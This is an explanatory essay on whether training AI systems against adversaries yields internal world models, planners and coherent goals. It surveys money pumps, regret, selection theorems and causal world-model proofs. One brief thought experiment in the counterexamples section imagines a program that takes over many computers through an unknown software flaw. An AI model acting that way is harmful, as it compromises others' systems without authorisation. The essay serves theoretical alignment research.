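# Does selection for robustness against adversaries produce goal-directed structure inside AI systems?

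## What it means to be unexploitable, robust and goal-directed

Developers train many AI systems against opponents, which makes the systems harder to beat. A program that learns chess or Go usually plays copies of itself, and each loss changes the program so that the moves that beat it work less well next time. Other systems train against people or programs that search for inputs that make the systems fail.

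Researchers in AI safety disagree about what else selection for robustness produces. A system that opponents rarely beat may have acquired a model of its surroundings, a way of planning with that model and a settled set of goals. If so, it could keep pursuing those goals in untested situations. Or it may play well without any of these. Some of the disagreement is about evidence, but a good deal of it arises because game theorists, philosophers and machine-learning researchers use words such as "exploitable" and "robust" in different senses.

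### Exploitability

In a two-player zero-sum game, whatever one player gains the other loses. Rock-paper-scissors is an example if a win scores 1, a loss scores -1 and a tie scores 0. A strategy is a complete rule for playing, and it may involve chance. "Always play rock" and "play each move a third of the time, at random" are both strategies. The best response to a fixed strategy is the strategy that does best against it, so the best response to "always play rock" is "always play paper".

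A strategy's worst-case payoff is what it earns when the opponent plays the best response to it. A maximin strategy makes this payoff as high as possible. The most a player can guarantee equals the least to which a perfect opponent can hold that player, and game theorists call this number the value of the game. In rock-paper-scissors, the value is zero and the maximin strategy is to choose each move at random with equal probability.

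Exploitability is the value of the game minus the strategy's worst-case payoff. In rock-paper-scissors, where the value is 0, "always rock" loses a point every round to "always paper", so its exploitability is 0 − (−1) = 1. If a player chooses rock half the time and the other two moves a quarter of the time each, "always paper" wins half the rounds and loses a quarter of them, so the exploitability is 0.25. Choosing each move a third of the time reduces it to zero.

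Exploitability is hard to compute in larger games because an exact answer requires a pass through every branch of the game. *Approximate Exploitability* (Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues, 2020) puts one form of two-player poker, with about 10^14 decision points, at the edge of what can feasibly be computed exactly. Go has roughly 10^170. Timbers and colleagues instead freeze the strategy under test and train a new opponent to beat it, which gives an estimate of how much the best response would win.

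Ordinary match results are a poor substitute for measuring a player's losses against best responses. In Leduc poker, a miniature version of the game, Timbers and colleagues trained a player with a standard learning method and matched it against a player built by an algorithm that approaches optimal play. The trained player lost by 0.72 points a game. Against best responses, its losses added up over both seats at the table were 4.78, slightly more than the 4.74 lost by a player that moves at random.

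Exploitability also doesn't measure how hard a weakness is to find. Timbers and colleagues point out that a strong chess program that loses to one obscure line of play and a program that resigns on the first move are both maximally exploitable. So they also look at how much training an opponent needs to find the winning line.

### Money pumps

Philosophers and economists use "exploitation" for a different kind of loss. A money pump is a series of trades that an agent with inconsistent preferences accepts one by one, and that leaves the agent worse off for certain. Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, gives an example set in a university in 1955. A dean has three contracts on the desk:

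| Contract | Post | Salary |
|---|---|---|
| A | Full professor | $5,000 |
| B | Associate professor | $5,500 |
| C | Assistant professor | $6,000 |

The candidate prefers A to B and B to C, since each step up in rank costs only $500, but prefers C to A, because $1,000 is a lot to give up. Starting with A, the candidate pays the dean $20 to swap it for C, another $20 to swap C for B, and another $20 to swap B for A. The candidate now holds the original contract and is $60 poorer, and the dean can repeat the trades.

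A candidate who knows all the offers in advance can escape this version. Taking B would lead to paying for A, and the candidate prefers C to an A that costs money, so they should stop after the first swap. Gustafsson therefore builds a pump that works even on a candidate with foresight. With the same contracts, the dean first offers to make no further offers if the candidate pays a small fee to keep A. If the candidate refuses, the dean will offer B, and if they refuse that too, C. The candidate can predict that they would take C at the last step, because they prefer it to A, and so would take B at the step before, because they prefer it to C. The first choice is therefore between B and A minus the fee. The candidate prefers A even with the fee, so they pay for a contract they could have kept for free by refusing all three offers.

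A chess novice who always prefers a win to a draw and a draw to a loss will lose to almost everyone, but no one can pump the novice for money, because these preferences contain no cycle to trade around. Conversely, the candidate in the dean's office could play rock, paper and scissors with equal probability, which has zero exploitability, and still lose $60 each time around a cycle of trades.

The two kinds of loss also differ in what the other side is allowed to know. A best response is tailored to the strategy it beats, and a chess master wins by seeing more than the novice does. Gustafsson counts a money pump as evidence of irrationality only if the victim knows the whole set-up beforehand, because losing to someone better informed need not show any fault in one's preferences. Getting better at a game makes a player harder to beat, but it does not remove the defect in preferences that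 a money pump requires.

### Regret and robustness

Most theorems about capable systems use regret instead of exploitability. A system's policy is the rule that determines its next action from what it has observed and any goal people give it. A policy's regret in an environment is the gap between how well it does there and how well the best policy for that environment would do.

Suppose a policy chooses between two drugs, one that cures 80% of patients and one that cures 50%. If it picks the worse drug for a fifth of the patients, it cures 74%, so its regret is 6 percentage points. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) divides this regret by the best achievable success rate, which here gives 7.5%. The paper shows that the result always equals the share of wrong choices times the difference between the two options' success rates, divided by the better option's success rate. Low regret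 therefore limits mistakes only where the options' success rates differ enough. If the drugs cured 80% and 79%, a policy could choose at random and have almost no regret.

A system can have low regret in one environment and high regret in another. *Math for AI safety* (Levine, 2026) describes a thermostat rewired to control an air conditioner instead of a heater. When the room gets colder, the thermostat increases its output, which cools the room further. Here, a robust system is one that keeps its regret low across a family of environments, including ones in which the mechanisms around it have changed.

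Researchers differ in how much robustness they require. Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models*, require low regret in every environment of the family, while Nayebi requires it only on average over a set of tasks. A policy that is perfect in 99 environments and fails completely in the hundredth has an average normalized regret of 1%. Its worst-case regret is 100%, which it would incur against an adversary that can choose the environment.

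Robustness is also distinct from versatility. *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (Yamin, Deka and colleagues, 2026) separates competence when the environment changes from competence at many goals within one environment. A thermostat that works at any setting on the dial has some versatility but no robustness.

These terms also apply to games, since an opponent with a fixed strategy can be treated as an environment. But a strategy with low exploitability can still have high regret. In rock-paper-scissors, the even mix of the three moves has zero exploitability. Against an opponent who always plays rock, it averages zero points per round, while always playing paper earns one, so its regret is 1.

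### Expected utility

An expected-utility maximizer always chooses the option with the highest probability-weighted average of a fixed utility function, which assigns a number to each outcome. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* gives the example of a walker deciding whether to carry an umbrella when the chance of rain is 0.6. Suppose the walker rates being dry but burdened at 5, being wet at 0, and being dry with free hands at 10. The walker carries the umbrella, because carrying it gives 5 for certain and leaving it gives an average of 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4. If the ratings were 4, 2 and 8, the outcomes would keep the same order, but leaving the umbrella would be better, at 4.4 against 4, so the sizes of the numbers matter as well as their order. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in the 1940s that anyone whose preferences among lotteries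 meet four conditions chooses as if maximizing the expected value of some utility function. Completeness means that the person can compare any two lotteries. Transitivity, which the dean's candidate violates, means that someone who likes L at least as much as M, and M at least as much as N, likes L at least as much as N. Continuity means that small changes in probability do not abruptly reverse a preference. Independence means that mixing two lotteries with the same third lottery, in the same proportion, does not change which of the two the person prefers. The utility function is unique except for the choice of its zero point and unit.

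The chess novice can satisfy all four conditions and still play badly by misjudging which moves lead to a win. The words "as if" also leave open whether the utility function corresponds to anything in the chooser's head. Philosophers disagree about this, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Normative Theories of Rational Choice: Rivals to Expected Utility* (2022). Some take utility to be a real quantity, such as strength of desire, while others treat it as a convenient way to represent preferences.

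### Behaviour and structure

The same distinction between behaviour and structure recurs throughout the debate. A system's behaviour is the full list of its responses to possible inputs, and its structure is the mechanism that produces them. *Behavior versus structure* gives simple examples. The expressions x + x and 2x give the same answer by different operations, and sorting algorithms such as quicksort and bubblesort put a list into the same order by different steps.

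Two programs can make identical moves in every game of noughts and crosses, even if they choose those moves differently. One searches through every possible continuation. The other has a lookup-table policy, meaning that it stores an action for each listed input and does no further computation. If neither ever loses, both have an exploitability of zero. On a board of four squares by four, however, the search program needs only the new rules to keep playing, while the table has no entries for the new positions.

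Agent structure is an internal organisation with three parts: a world model, a planner that uses it, and a representation of which outcomes are better than others. A world model is information from which one can predict the effects of actions or of changes in the environment. A conventional chess engine has all three parts explicitly. It can work out the position that follows any sequence of moves, it searches through such sequences, and it scores the positions at the end of them. A thermostat has no world model or planner, and at most a stored target temperature.

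This definition follows the one used by Dovetail, a research group that studies the mathematical foundations of agency. Dovetail's page *Agent* also lists a boundary and input and output channels, but the lookup table has those too, so they do not help settle the question. The page treats agent structure as a matter of degree and allows for the world model and planning to be mixed together. Dovetail's *Agent structure problem* presents the conjecture, not yet in mathematical form, that a system with agent-like behaviour probably has agent-like structure. A proof would be a selection theorem, which shows that any system passing a given performance test must have a given property.

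### Four links

The claim that adversaries turn a system into an agent is a chain of four separate claims:

1. *Training against adversaries produces low regret in many environments.* The even mix at rock-paper-scissors shows that being hard to beat does not guarantee this, so the claim depends on which adversaries the system meets and what the training rewards.
2. *Low regret in many environments requires information about the world.* Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, prove one version, in which the environment stays fixed and the goals vary. They assume only that the system succeeds nearly as often as the best possible policy would, and they make no assumption that its preferences are consistent.
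3. *That information takes the form of structure inside the system.* Theorems of this kind recover a world model from a system's behaviour. Levine notes of the result by Richens and Everitt that it leaves open how the system represents the model internally, or whether it does so at all.
4. *The structure includes goals that fit one utility function.* This is a claim about preferences, the subject of money-pump arguments, while the pressure at the start of the chain acts on performance.

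One view is that robust behaviour requires an agent inside the system, and people who hold it accept all four claims. A more limited view is that robustness requires a world model but no particular goal. People who hold this view accept that low regret requires information about the world, and some also accept that something inside the system corresponds to that information. A third view is that unexploitable play is only skill, and that adversaries can make a system very hard to beat without giving it a general world model, a planner or a consistent set of goals.

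## The case that robust behaviour requires an agent inside

Dovetail traces the modern form of the first view to a 2019 post by Scott Garrabrant, who researches the mathematics of agents, asking whether agent-like behaviour implies agent-like architecture. Garrabrant used "agent-like architecture" to mean roughly agent structure, with its world model, planner and goal. Garrabrant doubted that anyone could define these terms in a way that made the claim both true and useful, but thought that trying would help show what they should mean.

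The full conjecture allows the agent to be in the program, in the history that produced the program, or in whatever process singled the program out for attention. The second possibility answers the objection that a giant lookup table can copy any behaviour without planning. Garrabrant argued that someone has to work out what goes in the table, and that this may be impossible without an agent. The third possibility deals with a program that prints every possible table, because whoever picks out the one that plays superbly has had to do the planning.

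Allowing the agent to be in a system's history makes the conjecture easier to defend, but less useful for predicting what a trained system will do. A search program could have produced the lookup table for noughts and crosses, but the table would still have no entries for a larger board. Later versions of the conjecture require the agent to be inside the system.

### Selection theorems

John Wentworth, an independent AI alignment researcher, built a research programme around questions like Garrabrant's. *Selection Theorems* (Wentworth, 2021) starts from the observation that natural selection, machine-learning training and competition for profit all favour systems that do well by some measure. He wants selection theorems to cover what parts the resulting systems have, how those parts pass information to each other and to the outside world, and how they correspond to physical things in the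 system, such as cells or circuits.

Existing theorems cover little of this. The coherence theorems use reasoning like the money pump to argue that an agent must act as if it were maximizing expected utility, which involves a utility function and a set of probabilities. They establish only that the system behaves as if it had these two parts, not that it physically contains them.

Wentworth described two puzzles behind the programme in AXRP's *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth* (2022), a podcast interview. One concerns the bacterium E. coli, which biologists describe as collecting information, modelling its surroundings and making decisions. It finds sugar by a simple rule. It keeps swimming if the sugar concentration is rising, and otherwise stops, tumbles and sets off in a random direction. Biologists' detailed models of the cell are simple dynamical systems with some feedback loops,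 and biologists have no method for identifying which part is a goal or a world model. Wentworth thinks neural networks present the same difficulty.

The other puzzle concerns financial markets. An efficient market is very hard to extract money from, so the coherence theorems suggest that the market as a whole should have a utility function. Wentworth found that economists had already shown otherwise. Suppose a group of traders starts with 100 shares each of Apple and Google and ends up with 150 of each. The rate at which the group will now swap one for the other depends on the trades that got it there. If those trades enriched people who are keen on Apple, the group might want two Google shares for each Apple share, but after different trades it might swap one for one. No utility function that depends only on the group's holdings can produce both rates.

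Wentworth's repair gives such a system several utility functions and requires only that it never pass up a change that is better by one of them and worse by none. On this version of the first view, the system therefore needs goals of some kind, but they need not fit one utility function. Katja Grace, who researches AI risk, separately supports the stronger claim by arguing that incoherence puts a system at a disadvantage.

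A reviewer of *Selection Theorems*, writing as DragonGod, doubted that selection has to produce agents. DragonGod called the programme the most promising of its kind, but pointed out that base language models, which developers train only to predict text, are powerful and do not match the usual picture of an agent. DragonGod wanted the theorems to describe what sort of object a given selection process produces, without assuming it is an agent.

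### The agent-like structure problem

In 2022 Thomas Kwa offered $5,000 to anyone who could precisely state and prove the programme's target theorem before Wentworth did. Wentworth (2022) then explained in *Clarifying the Agent-Like Structure Problem* what would count as a solution. The theorem's premise is that a system robustly steers far-away parts of the world into a small share of their possible states. A courier firm does this when it delivers a parcel to one particular house overseas, because the parcel could have ended up in many other places. The conclusion is that the system very probably has an internal world model and a search process, and that this probability approaches 1 as, for example, the system gets larger.

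Wentworth uses "search" to mean a process that takes in a goal, from a fairly broad range of possible goals, and returns a plan. It need not list every possible action and check the results. The search process must also be a separable part of the system, which means that it interacts with the rest almost entirely through the goal it receives and the plan it returns. The world model is another separable part, which takes in observations and answers the search process's queries. In a system built this way, someone could in principle give the search process a new goal without changing anything else.

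For Wentworth, proving that a system behaves as if it had these parts is not enough. This standard excludes the coherence theorems and the good regulator theorem of 1970, in which Roger Conant and Ross Ashby argued that anything able to control a system must in some sense be a model of it. It would also exclude results that only recover a world model from a system's choices.

A disproof has to rule out every mathematical setting that plausibly fits the real world, whereas a proof can use any one of them. Rice's theorem, which Wentworth expected some people to cite, is therefore not enough for a disproof. It implies that no general procedure can settle non-trivial questions about what arbitrary programs do, but animals and neural networks are not arbitrary programs, and their surroundings have helpful regularities, such as a limit on how fast information travels.

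Wentworth expects search inside trained systems mainly because it saves space. If a procedure needs only a few of a neural network's parameters, the others can take almost any value. More of the network's possible settings therefore carry out that procedure, and training is more likely to land on one of them. For a network that faces varied problems, a few general tools would take up less room than a separate trick for each. Search is a good candidate for such a tool because it can use itself to solve parts of a problem. To plan a drive from Los Angeles to Seattle, it helps to plan the drive from Los Angeles to Sacramento first, and a procedure that accepts any destination can do both.

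### Altair's formal version

Alex Altair set out Dovetail's version of the problem in April 2024, after working on it with a team of six. It has six ingredients:

1. At each step, the environment sends the policy an observation, which is 0 or 1. The policy updates its memory and replies with an action, also 0 or 1, and the environment changes in response.
2. A class of environments contains all the worlds that the policy might face.
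3. A class of policies contains lookup tables, utility maximizers and many other kinds of program, so that the theorem does not assume what it sets out to prove.
4. A performance filter runs every policy in every environment for *t* steps and discards those whose overall score is more than δ below the ideal.
5. A length limit discards every policy whose description is longer than *n*. The limit has to be generous enough to admit at least one real agent, since a ten-line program can do only so much.
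6. A measure of structure, struct(π), gives each policy π a number from 0 for a lookup table to 1 for an ideal agent.

Altair hopes to show that every policy left after both filters satisfies

struct(π) ≥ 1 − ε(*t*, δ, *n*).

Here ε is the furthest that a surviving policy can fall short of full agent structure. If ε were 0.1, every survivor would score at least 0.9 for agent structure. If it were 1, the inequality would hold for any policy and so would be uninformative. The hope is that ε shrinks towards zero as the trials get longer and the required trial scores get closer to ideal. Someone could then use a neural network's size, trial length and trial score to calculate the least agent structure it could contain.

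Altair acknowledges that this is not yet a precise conjecture, because most of its terms are undefined. The largest gap is a measure of how much agent structure a program contains. Without that measure, nobody can check the inequality for even a single program. Altair also allows that some policies might perform perfectly with no agent structure at all, and would find a proof of that just as exciting.

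### Why the length limit matters

A lookup table can match any policy over a finite number of steps, so a performance filter alone cannot exclude tables. But the table needs a row for every possible history, and if each observation is 0 or 1, each further observation doubles the number of histories. Histories of 30 observations need about 1.07 billion rows (2^30), and histories of 40 need about 1.1 trillion. By contrast, the rule "choose whichever of 0 and 1 has come up more often" takes a line or two of code and covers histories of any length.

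Harwood (2025), in *Ruling out lookup tables*, calculated how much testing is needed to rule out a lookup table when the tester knows the program's length. A table has to store an entry for every input and every output, and *m* different entries take up at least *m* × log₂(*m*) bits, even with the best possible compression. Suppose a million-bit program seems to add a thousand zeros to the end of whatever it receives. A table of that size can hold at most about 63,000 entries, enough for 31,500 inputs and their outputs. If the program gives the right answer for more inputs than that, it cannot be a table.

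The calculation doesn't show what the program is instead. It might compute some other function that agrees with the expected one on the inputs tested, or it might be partly a lookup table. Harwood gives the example of a program that calculates the last digit of a number and then looks up the square of that digit in a short list. Harwood counts this as computing the function, because the first step captures something true of every input. A commenter replied that almost all real programs mix calculation with lookup, and that it matters far more which algorithm a system uses than whether it is a table.

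The wall-following rule for mazes shows that a policy can pass both filters without planning. Altair imagines environments that are all mazes without loops, and a score that depends only on whether the policy reaches the end. Following the left-hand wall always works, however large the maze. The rule passes the performance filter because its score is perfect, and it passes the length limit because it is short. Yet it uses no map, and it would be useless for almost any other goal.

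Altair responds by requiring more varied environments. In a maze with loops, a policy that follows the left-hand wall can circle a detached block forever and never reach the exit. But a more elaborate rule of thumb might handle loops, and another might handle the next complication. The conjecture depends on a class of environments in which every such rule fails but agents can still succeed, and nobody has yet specified one.

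### What adversaries add

An adversary can supply the variety that the simple mazes lack. Suppose a table holds the right action for all but one in a thousand of the possible histories of 30 observations. If coin tosses decide the observations, about one run in a thousand will end at a gap in the table, but an adversary who knows the gaps can choose observations that lead to one every time. Filling nine-tenths of the gaps would not help, because the adversary would use one of the rest. Chess players do something similar when they make an unusual early move to take an opponent out of memorized openings.

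A general procedure can work out a reply to a new position, so it survives the attacks that defeat the lookup table. If opponents keep steering play towards unfamiliar situations, training should favour such procedures over stored answers. Altair suggests that a robustness test could even replace the length limit, since any finite table may do badly in some larger class of environments.

In a comment on *Clarifying the Agent-Like Structure Problem*, a reader called Thane extended the argument from general procedures to agents. To control a distant part of the world, a system has to control the chain of causes leading there and cancel out everything else that acts on it, and both require prediction. The system also has limited memory and time, and it will often face unfamiliar attacks. So it needs an efficient way to turn predictions into countermeasures, and Thane expects this to be a general-purpose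 algorithm that can extract solutions from a world model whatever the goal.

Thane's example is a thermostat that keeps a room at a set temperature while a hostile human civilization tries to cool it down. An ordinary thermostat only has to turn the heating on and off. This one would have to deal with people who cut its power, knock holes in the walls and then try something else, so any list of prepared responses would soon fail. Wentworth replied that robustness had always been part of the intended problem, and added the word "robustly" to the premise.

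The argument is strongest against opponents like the hostile civilization, which can try anything. Noughts and crosses has only a few thousand positions, so a complete table can list a reply to each. In rock-paper-scissors, choosing each move at random with equal probability is a fixed rule that needs no predictions. The argument therefore applies where opponents have too many options for a table or a fixed rule to cover.

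### Counterexamples and replies

Other readers of *Clarifying the Agent-Like Structure Problem* looked for things that steer the world without planning. One suggested a nuclear bomb, which reliably changes everything for miles around. But the wreckage can take very many forms, so the bomb does not steer the world towards a small share of its possible states. It also does the same thing whatever its surroundings, and a second reader thought the theorem should require actions suited to the starting situation.

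A virus that makes a whole population cough is a better candidate, since coughing is a specific outcome. The second reader answered that immune systems and vaccines would catch up with the virus unless it evolved. Evolution itself is harder to dismiss, because natural selection shapes organisms to fit their world and spreads them across it, often changing the places they colonize. Their DNA does reflect the world in a way, and mating choices are a very short-sighted sort of planning. But this description felt strained to the second reader, who suspected that "world model" and "planning" might be the wrong concepts.

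The first reader also proposed a computer that waits 24 hours and then takes over many others by exploiting an unknown flaw in their software. The second reader replied that the takeover would stop once someone patched the flaw, whereas an agent could look for another. Someone else appealed to causal history, as Garrabrant had, arguing that computers hardly ever contain such a program unless a person has written it, and that the person has a world model. The first reader replied that a person is a far more complicated arrangement of atoms than the program is, so if improbability rules out the program, it should rule out people too.

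Another objection is that the world model and the planner may not have to be separate. An agent could form its best model of the world and then use that model to improve its plan bit by bit. One reader sketched a program that should arrive at the same plan differently. It samples many possible world models, adjusts the plan slightly to suit each one, gives more weight to those that fit the evidence, and repeats. It never stores an overall model of the world, so inspecting its memory would not reveal one. High performance therefore cannot guarantee separate parts. The reader noted that this program generally needs more computation, and asked whether the most efficient version would have to separate the two. Altair's filter would not settle that, because it limits a program's length and not its running time.

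The same reader described a case in which speeding up a system does give it a world model and a planner. A central computer sends out simple robots each day, keeps the designs that gathered the most of some resource, and builds more like them. It is hard to locate a world model or planner in this system. Then someone speeds it up by having the computer learn from video of the robots to predict how well each design will do, and search for designs with good predictions. Now the predictor is clearly a world model and the search is clearly a planner. This supports a more cautious version of the first view, in which limits on time and memory push successful systems towards agent structure, but success alone does not require it.

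Wentworth suspected that a good counterexample would show that the problem statement was missing something, as it had once been missing robustness, rather than that the basic idea was false. This view is reasonable while the idea is still vague, but it makes the conjecture hard to refute. One of Garrabrant's readers tried to define agent-like behaviour so that it would include bacteria but exclude a shining star, and noticed that making the claim more precise brought it closer to a tautology.

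Even a successful proof might reveal little about a system's goals. Altair suggests scoring policies by expected utility, but warns that high-scoring policies need not be utility maximizers. Some may break the axioms of expected utility and still tend to bring about better outcomes. Others may pursue a different utility function that is similar enough to the one used for scoring. For example, a financial adviser who cares only about commission can do well for clients as long as commission rises with their returns. Altair also told a reader that the filter would miss a second agent hidden inside a policy if that agent did not affect the score during the trial.

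### Results since 2024

Researchers have since proved parts of what the programme needs. Harwood calls one result, *Ruling out lookup tables*, a very weak selection theorem. *Robust Finite Policies are Nontrivially Structured*, which came out of a Dovetail fellowship, finds loops inside robust policies that run on simple finite machines, but describes these loops as a long way from agent structure.

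Other work concerns world models. Richens and colleagues show that a world model can be recovered from the choices of a system that can achieve many goals. Nayebi, who cites Wentworth's programme as a model for the work, proves that an agent with low average regret must hold predictive information in its memory. Harwood, Faustino and Altair (2026), in *Information-theoretic analysis of world models in optimal reward maximizers*, calculate how much an optimal policy reveals about its environment, but make no claim about the form a world model takes inside the system. None of these results shows that a system contains the separable search process that Wentworth's problem requires.

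Research on language models has raised doubts about the argument that training favours compact, general tools. *LLMs as giant lookup tables of shallow circuits* (2026) proposes that these models work mostly by combining many short computations, each a shallow heuristic. The author doubts that they carry out general-purpose search, partly because a model writes one token, or fragment of text, at a time, and each token carries only about ten bits. The author expects search to need long chains of computation on a world model. Commenters objected that a model can also use the internal results of its earlier steps, which hold far more than ten bits.

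One commenter suggested that gradient descent, the usual method for training neural networks, might produce narrow tools because it adjusts every parameter to improve performance on individual examples. This may favour a separate trick for each kind of example. Evolution, by contrast, keeps random changes that help over a whole lifetime, which favours abilities that are useful in many situations. Another commenter replied that evolution mostly produces narrow intelligence too, and that humans are an exception.

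Language models might be able to plan even if the shallow-circuits account is correct. Some commenters compared them to people, who also rely mostly on simple habits of thought but can reason through long problems by combining many simple thoughts. A model that planned this way would behave like an agent over many steps, but it might contain no separate planner.

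## The case that robustness forces a world model but no particular goal

Several theorems show that a robust system must have information about how its environment works, but nobody has proved that it must contain a planner. These theorems are the main support for the view that robustness requires a world model and leaves the system's goal open. Most of them give a procedure for inferring facts about an environment from the choices of a system that does well there. If the procedure works on every such system, then no system can do well there without containing that information in some form.

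Richens and colleagues point out that, under the good regulator theorem, even a controller that takes the same action in every state can count as a model of what it controls. The newer theorems set a higher standard, under which a world model must give the probabilities of outcomes to within a stated error.

### Causal networks and interventions

A causal network is a diagram with no loops, in which an arrow runs from each variable to every variable it directly affects. Each variable has a table of probabilities, which depend on the variables whose arrows lead into it. A simple weather network has one arrow from air pressure to the needle of a barometer and another from air pressure to rain.

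An intervention changes a variable from outside and leaves the other mechanisms as they were. Holding a barometer's needle at "low" removes the arrow from air pressure to the needle in the causal diagram, because the pressure no longer moves it. A falling needle is normally a sign of rain, but pushing the needle down does not make rain more likely. Researchers write do(X = 1) for the intervention that forces X to equal 1.

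Correlations alone often cannot show which way an arrow in a causal network points. Suppose X and Y can each be 0 or 1, and X is 1 half the time. Y is 1 in 90% of the cases where X is 1 and in 20% of the cases where X is 0, so it is 1 in 55% of cases overall. A network in which X causes Y fits these figures, and so does one in which Y causes X. The two networks differ only in what they predict about interventions. Forcing X to 0 lowers the chance that Y is 1 to 20% if X causes Y, but leaves it at 55% if Y causes X.

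### Robustness to changes in the environment

Richens and Everitt prove that a robust agent has to get such arrows right. Their agent observes some or none of the variables in a causal network and makes one decision. Its utility function then gives it a score that depends on the decision and the variables. Before each decision, the agent is told which intervention has taken place, but it can't practise in the changed environment.

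The proof makes two assumptions. The first is that the decision does not affect any variable that matters to the score. A diagnosis, for example, does not change which disease the patient has. This assumption covers prediction and classification but excludes most control problems, such as driving. The second is that the best policy depends on the environment. If one decision were best in every environment, the agent could always make it without knowing anything about the environment.

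The agent must keep its regret low under every local intervention, meaning any change to a variable by a rule that ignores all the other variables. The rule might, for example, fix the variable at one value, move an object in an image or swap 0 and 1. The agent also has to cope with mixtures, in which chance decides between several interventions, and with being unable to see variables it normally observes. Mixtures can produce any probability distribution over the variables, so this family of changes is very large. Richens and Everitt count adversarial changes to a system's inputs among the shifts that interventions can describe, so the family includes an opponent who can tamper with anything in the environment. It does not include an opponent who changes the scoring, introduces new variables or selects which cases the agent sees.

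Under these conditions, someone who knows an agent's optimal policies for all the interventions can recover every arrow and probability in the part of the causal network that influences the score, even for hidden variables that the agent never observes. The exceptions require an exact coincidence, such as X changing how widely Y varies but not its average, when only the average affects the score. Such a coincidence has probability zero if the network's probabilities are drawn at random from a smooth distribution.

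### Recovering the network from an agent's guesses

The proof looks for points at which the agent's best decision flips. Take the network in which X causes Y, and give the agent one point for guessing Y correctly. The agent sees neither variable but knows which intervention has taken place. A questioner who knows the scoring, but not the network, can proceed as follows:

1. *Force X to 1.* Y is now 1 with probability 0.9, so the agent guesses 1.
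2. *Keep X at 1, and also force Y to 0 with probability q.* Y is now 1 with probability 0.9 × (1 − q). As the questioner raises q from zero, the agent's guess flips to 0 when this product reaches one half, at q = 0.444.
3. *Work backwards from the flip.* The questioner divides 0.5 by 1 − 0.444 and gets 0.9, the chance that Y is 1 when X is 1.
4. *Force X to 0, and force Y to 1 with probability q.* The agent starts by guessing 0. The chance that Y is 1 is 0.2 + 0.8q, which reaches one half at q = 0.375. From this flip the questioner can calculate the 0.2.

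The agent never states a probability. Each answer is a bare 0 or 1, and the information lies in where the answers change.

The flips also show the direction of the arrow. If Y had caused X, forcing X would have left the chance that Y is 1 at 0.55. The agent would then guess 1 for either value of X, and if the questioner forced Y to 0 with increasing probability q, the flip would come at q = 0.091 for both values of X. An agent that had the arrow backwards would guess 1 after someone forced X to 0. It would be right 20% of the time, while the best guess is right 80% of the time, so its regret would be 0.6.

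Real systems are not optimal, so Richens and Everitt also prove an approximate version. Suppose the agent's regret can be as high as 0.05. Near the flip point the two guesses are almost equally good, so the agent can flip too early or too late with little regret. The flip can happen anywhere between q = 0.417 and q = 0.472, so the questioner's estimate of the true value, 0.9, can fall anywhere from 0.857 to 0.947. When regret is small, the error in the estimate grows in proportion to it.

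The procedure then misses some weak arrows. For example, if Y were 1 with probability 0.9 when X is 1 and 0.88 when X is 0, an agent with this much regret would not need to know that X affects Y. But the procedure never adds an arrow that does not exist. Richens and Everitt also tested it on 1,000 randomly generated environments, each with two hidden variables. Even from agents with fairly high regret, it recovered the causal structure far more accurately than random guessing would.

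### Changes that nobody announces

The theorem assumes that the agent receives a description of every change, whereas opponents do not announce their attacks. Richens and Everitt reply that coping without a description is strictly harder. An agent that can do so could also be given a description and ignore it, so the theorem applies to that agent too.

The reply is correct, but it applies only to agents that manage without a description, and sometimes no agent can. Suppose the agent in the X–Y example isn't told whether X is 1 or 0. Always guessing 1 gives a regret of 0.6 when X is 0, and always guessing 0 gives a regret of 0.8 when X is 1. The best compromise is to guess randomly, choosing 1 four-sevenths of the time, which gives a regret of about 0.34 in both cases. To do better, the agent needs evidence about what has changed.

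Yamin and colleagues study agents that have to gather this evidence and keep it in memory. They prove that if two environments require different actions in the same state, a near-optimal agent must have different memories in each when it reaches that state. For example, suppose a robot reaches the same junction after ten steps in either of two buildings, and should turn left in one and right in the other. A wrong turn lowers its score by one point, points lose 1% of their value with each step of delay, and the robot's total is never more than 0.1 below the best possible. The theorem then implies that someone who saw only the robot's memory at the junction could name the building at least 88% of the time.

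This shows that the robot remembers which building it is in, but not that it has a map. To recover what each action does, Yamin and colleagues also assume that the memory holds enough information to predict the best achievable score on a set of extra one-step goals. The best score on such a goal is the expected result of an action, so the assumption already contains much of the conclusion.

*Planning under Distribution Shifts with Causal POMDPs* (2026) describes how a planner could use a causal model when it does not know what has changed. The planner assigns probabilities to both the current state and the change that may have occurred. This is evidence that a causal model can be enough for planning under unannounced changes, but not that such planning requires one.

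### Many goals in one environment

Richens and colleagues keep the environment fixed and vary the goals. The environment has a finite number of states. The agent always sees the current state and can get from any state to any other. A goal is a list of steps to complete in order, or a choice between several such lists. One list might be to reach the kitchen and then switch on the dishwasher. The goal's depth is the number of steps in its longest list. An agent with a failure rate of 0.1 succeeds at least 90% as often as the best possible policy, whichever goal it receives.

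The proof uses goals that work like bets. Suppose someone wants to find out how often a robot's gripper lifts a block successfully. They give the robot ten attempts and two ways to achieve its goal: lift the block at most six times, or lift it more than six times. The robot must commit to one option with its first action. If the gripper works 70% of the time, the robot has a 65% chance of lifting the block more than six times, so a competent robot chooses that option.

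The questioner then moves the dividing line to seven. The probability of at most seven lifts is 62%, so the robot switches. For a perfect robot, a switch at this line means the gripper works between about 65% and 74% of the time, and more attempts would narrow the range. The questioner can repeat the test for every state, action and outcome to build a complete table of what each action leads to.

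Each attempt adds two steps to the goal, one for trying the gripper and one for the result, and the opening commitment adds another. Ten attempts therefore make a goal of depth 21. If P is the true probability of an outcome, P̂ the estimate, *n* the greatest depth the agent can handle and δ its failure rate, Richens and colleagues prove that

|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

The formula gives these limits on the error:

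| True probability | Failure rate | Depth 51 | Depth 501 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.105 | 0.033 |
| 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.316 | 0.100 |
| 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.021 | 0.007 |

An unreliable agent must still have an accurate world model if it can achieve long enough goals. An agent that succeeds only a tenth as often as the best policy, but at goals of depth 501, must have about as accurate a model as one that succeeds nine-tenths as often at depth 51. The guarantee is weak for rare outcomes. At depth 51, the model's error for an outcome with probability 0.01 can be twice that probability, so the agent may never have learned that the outcome can happen.

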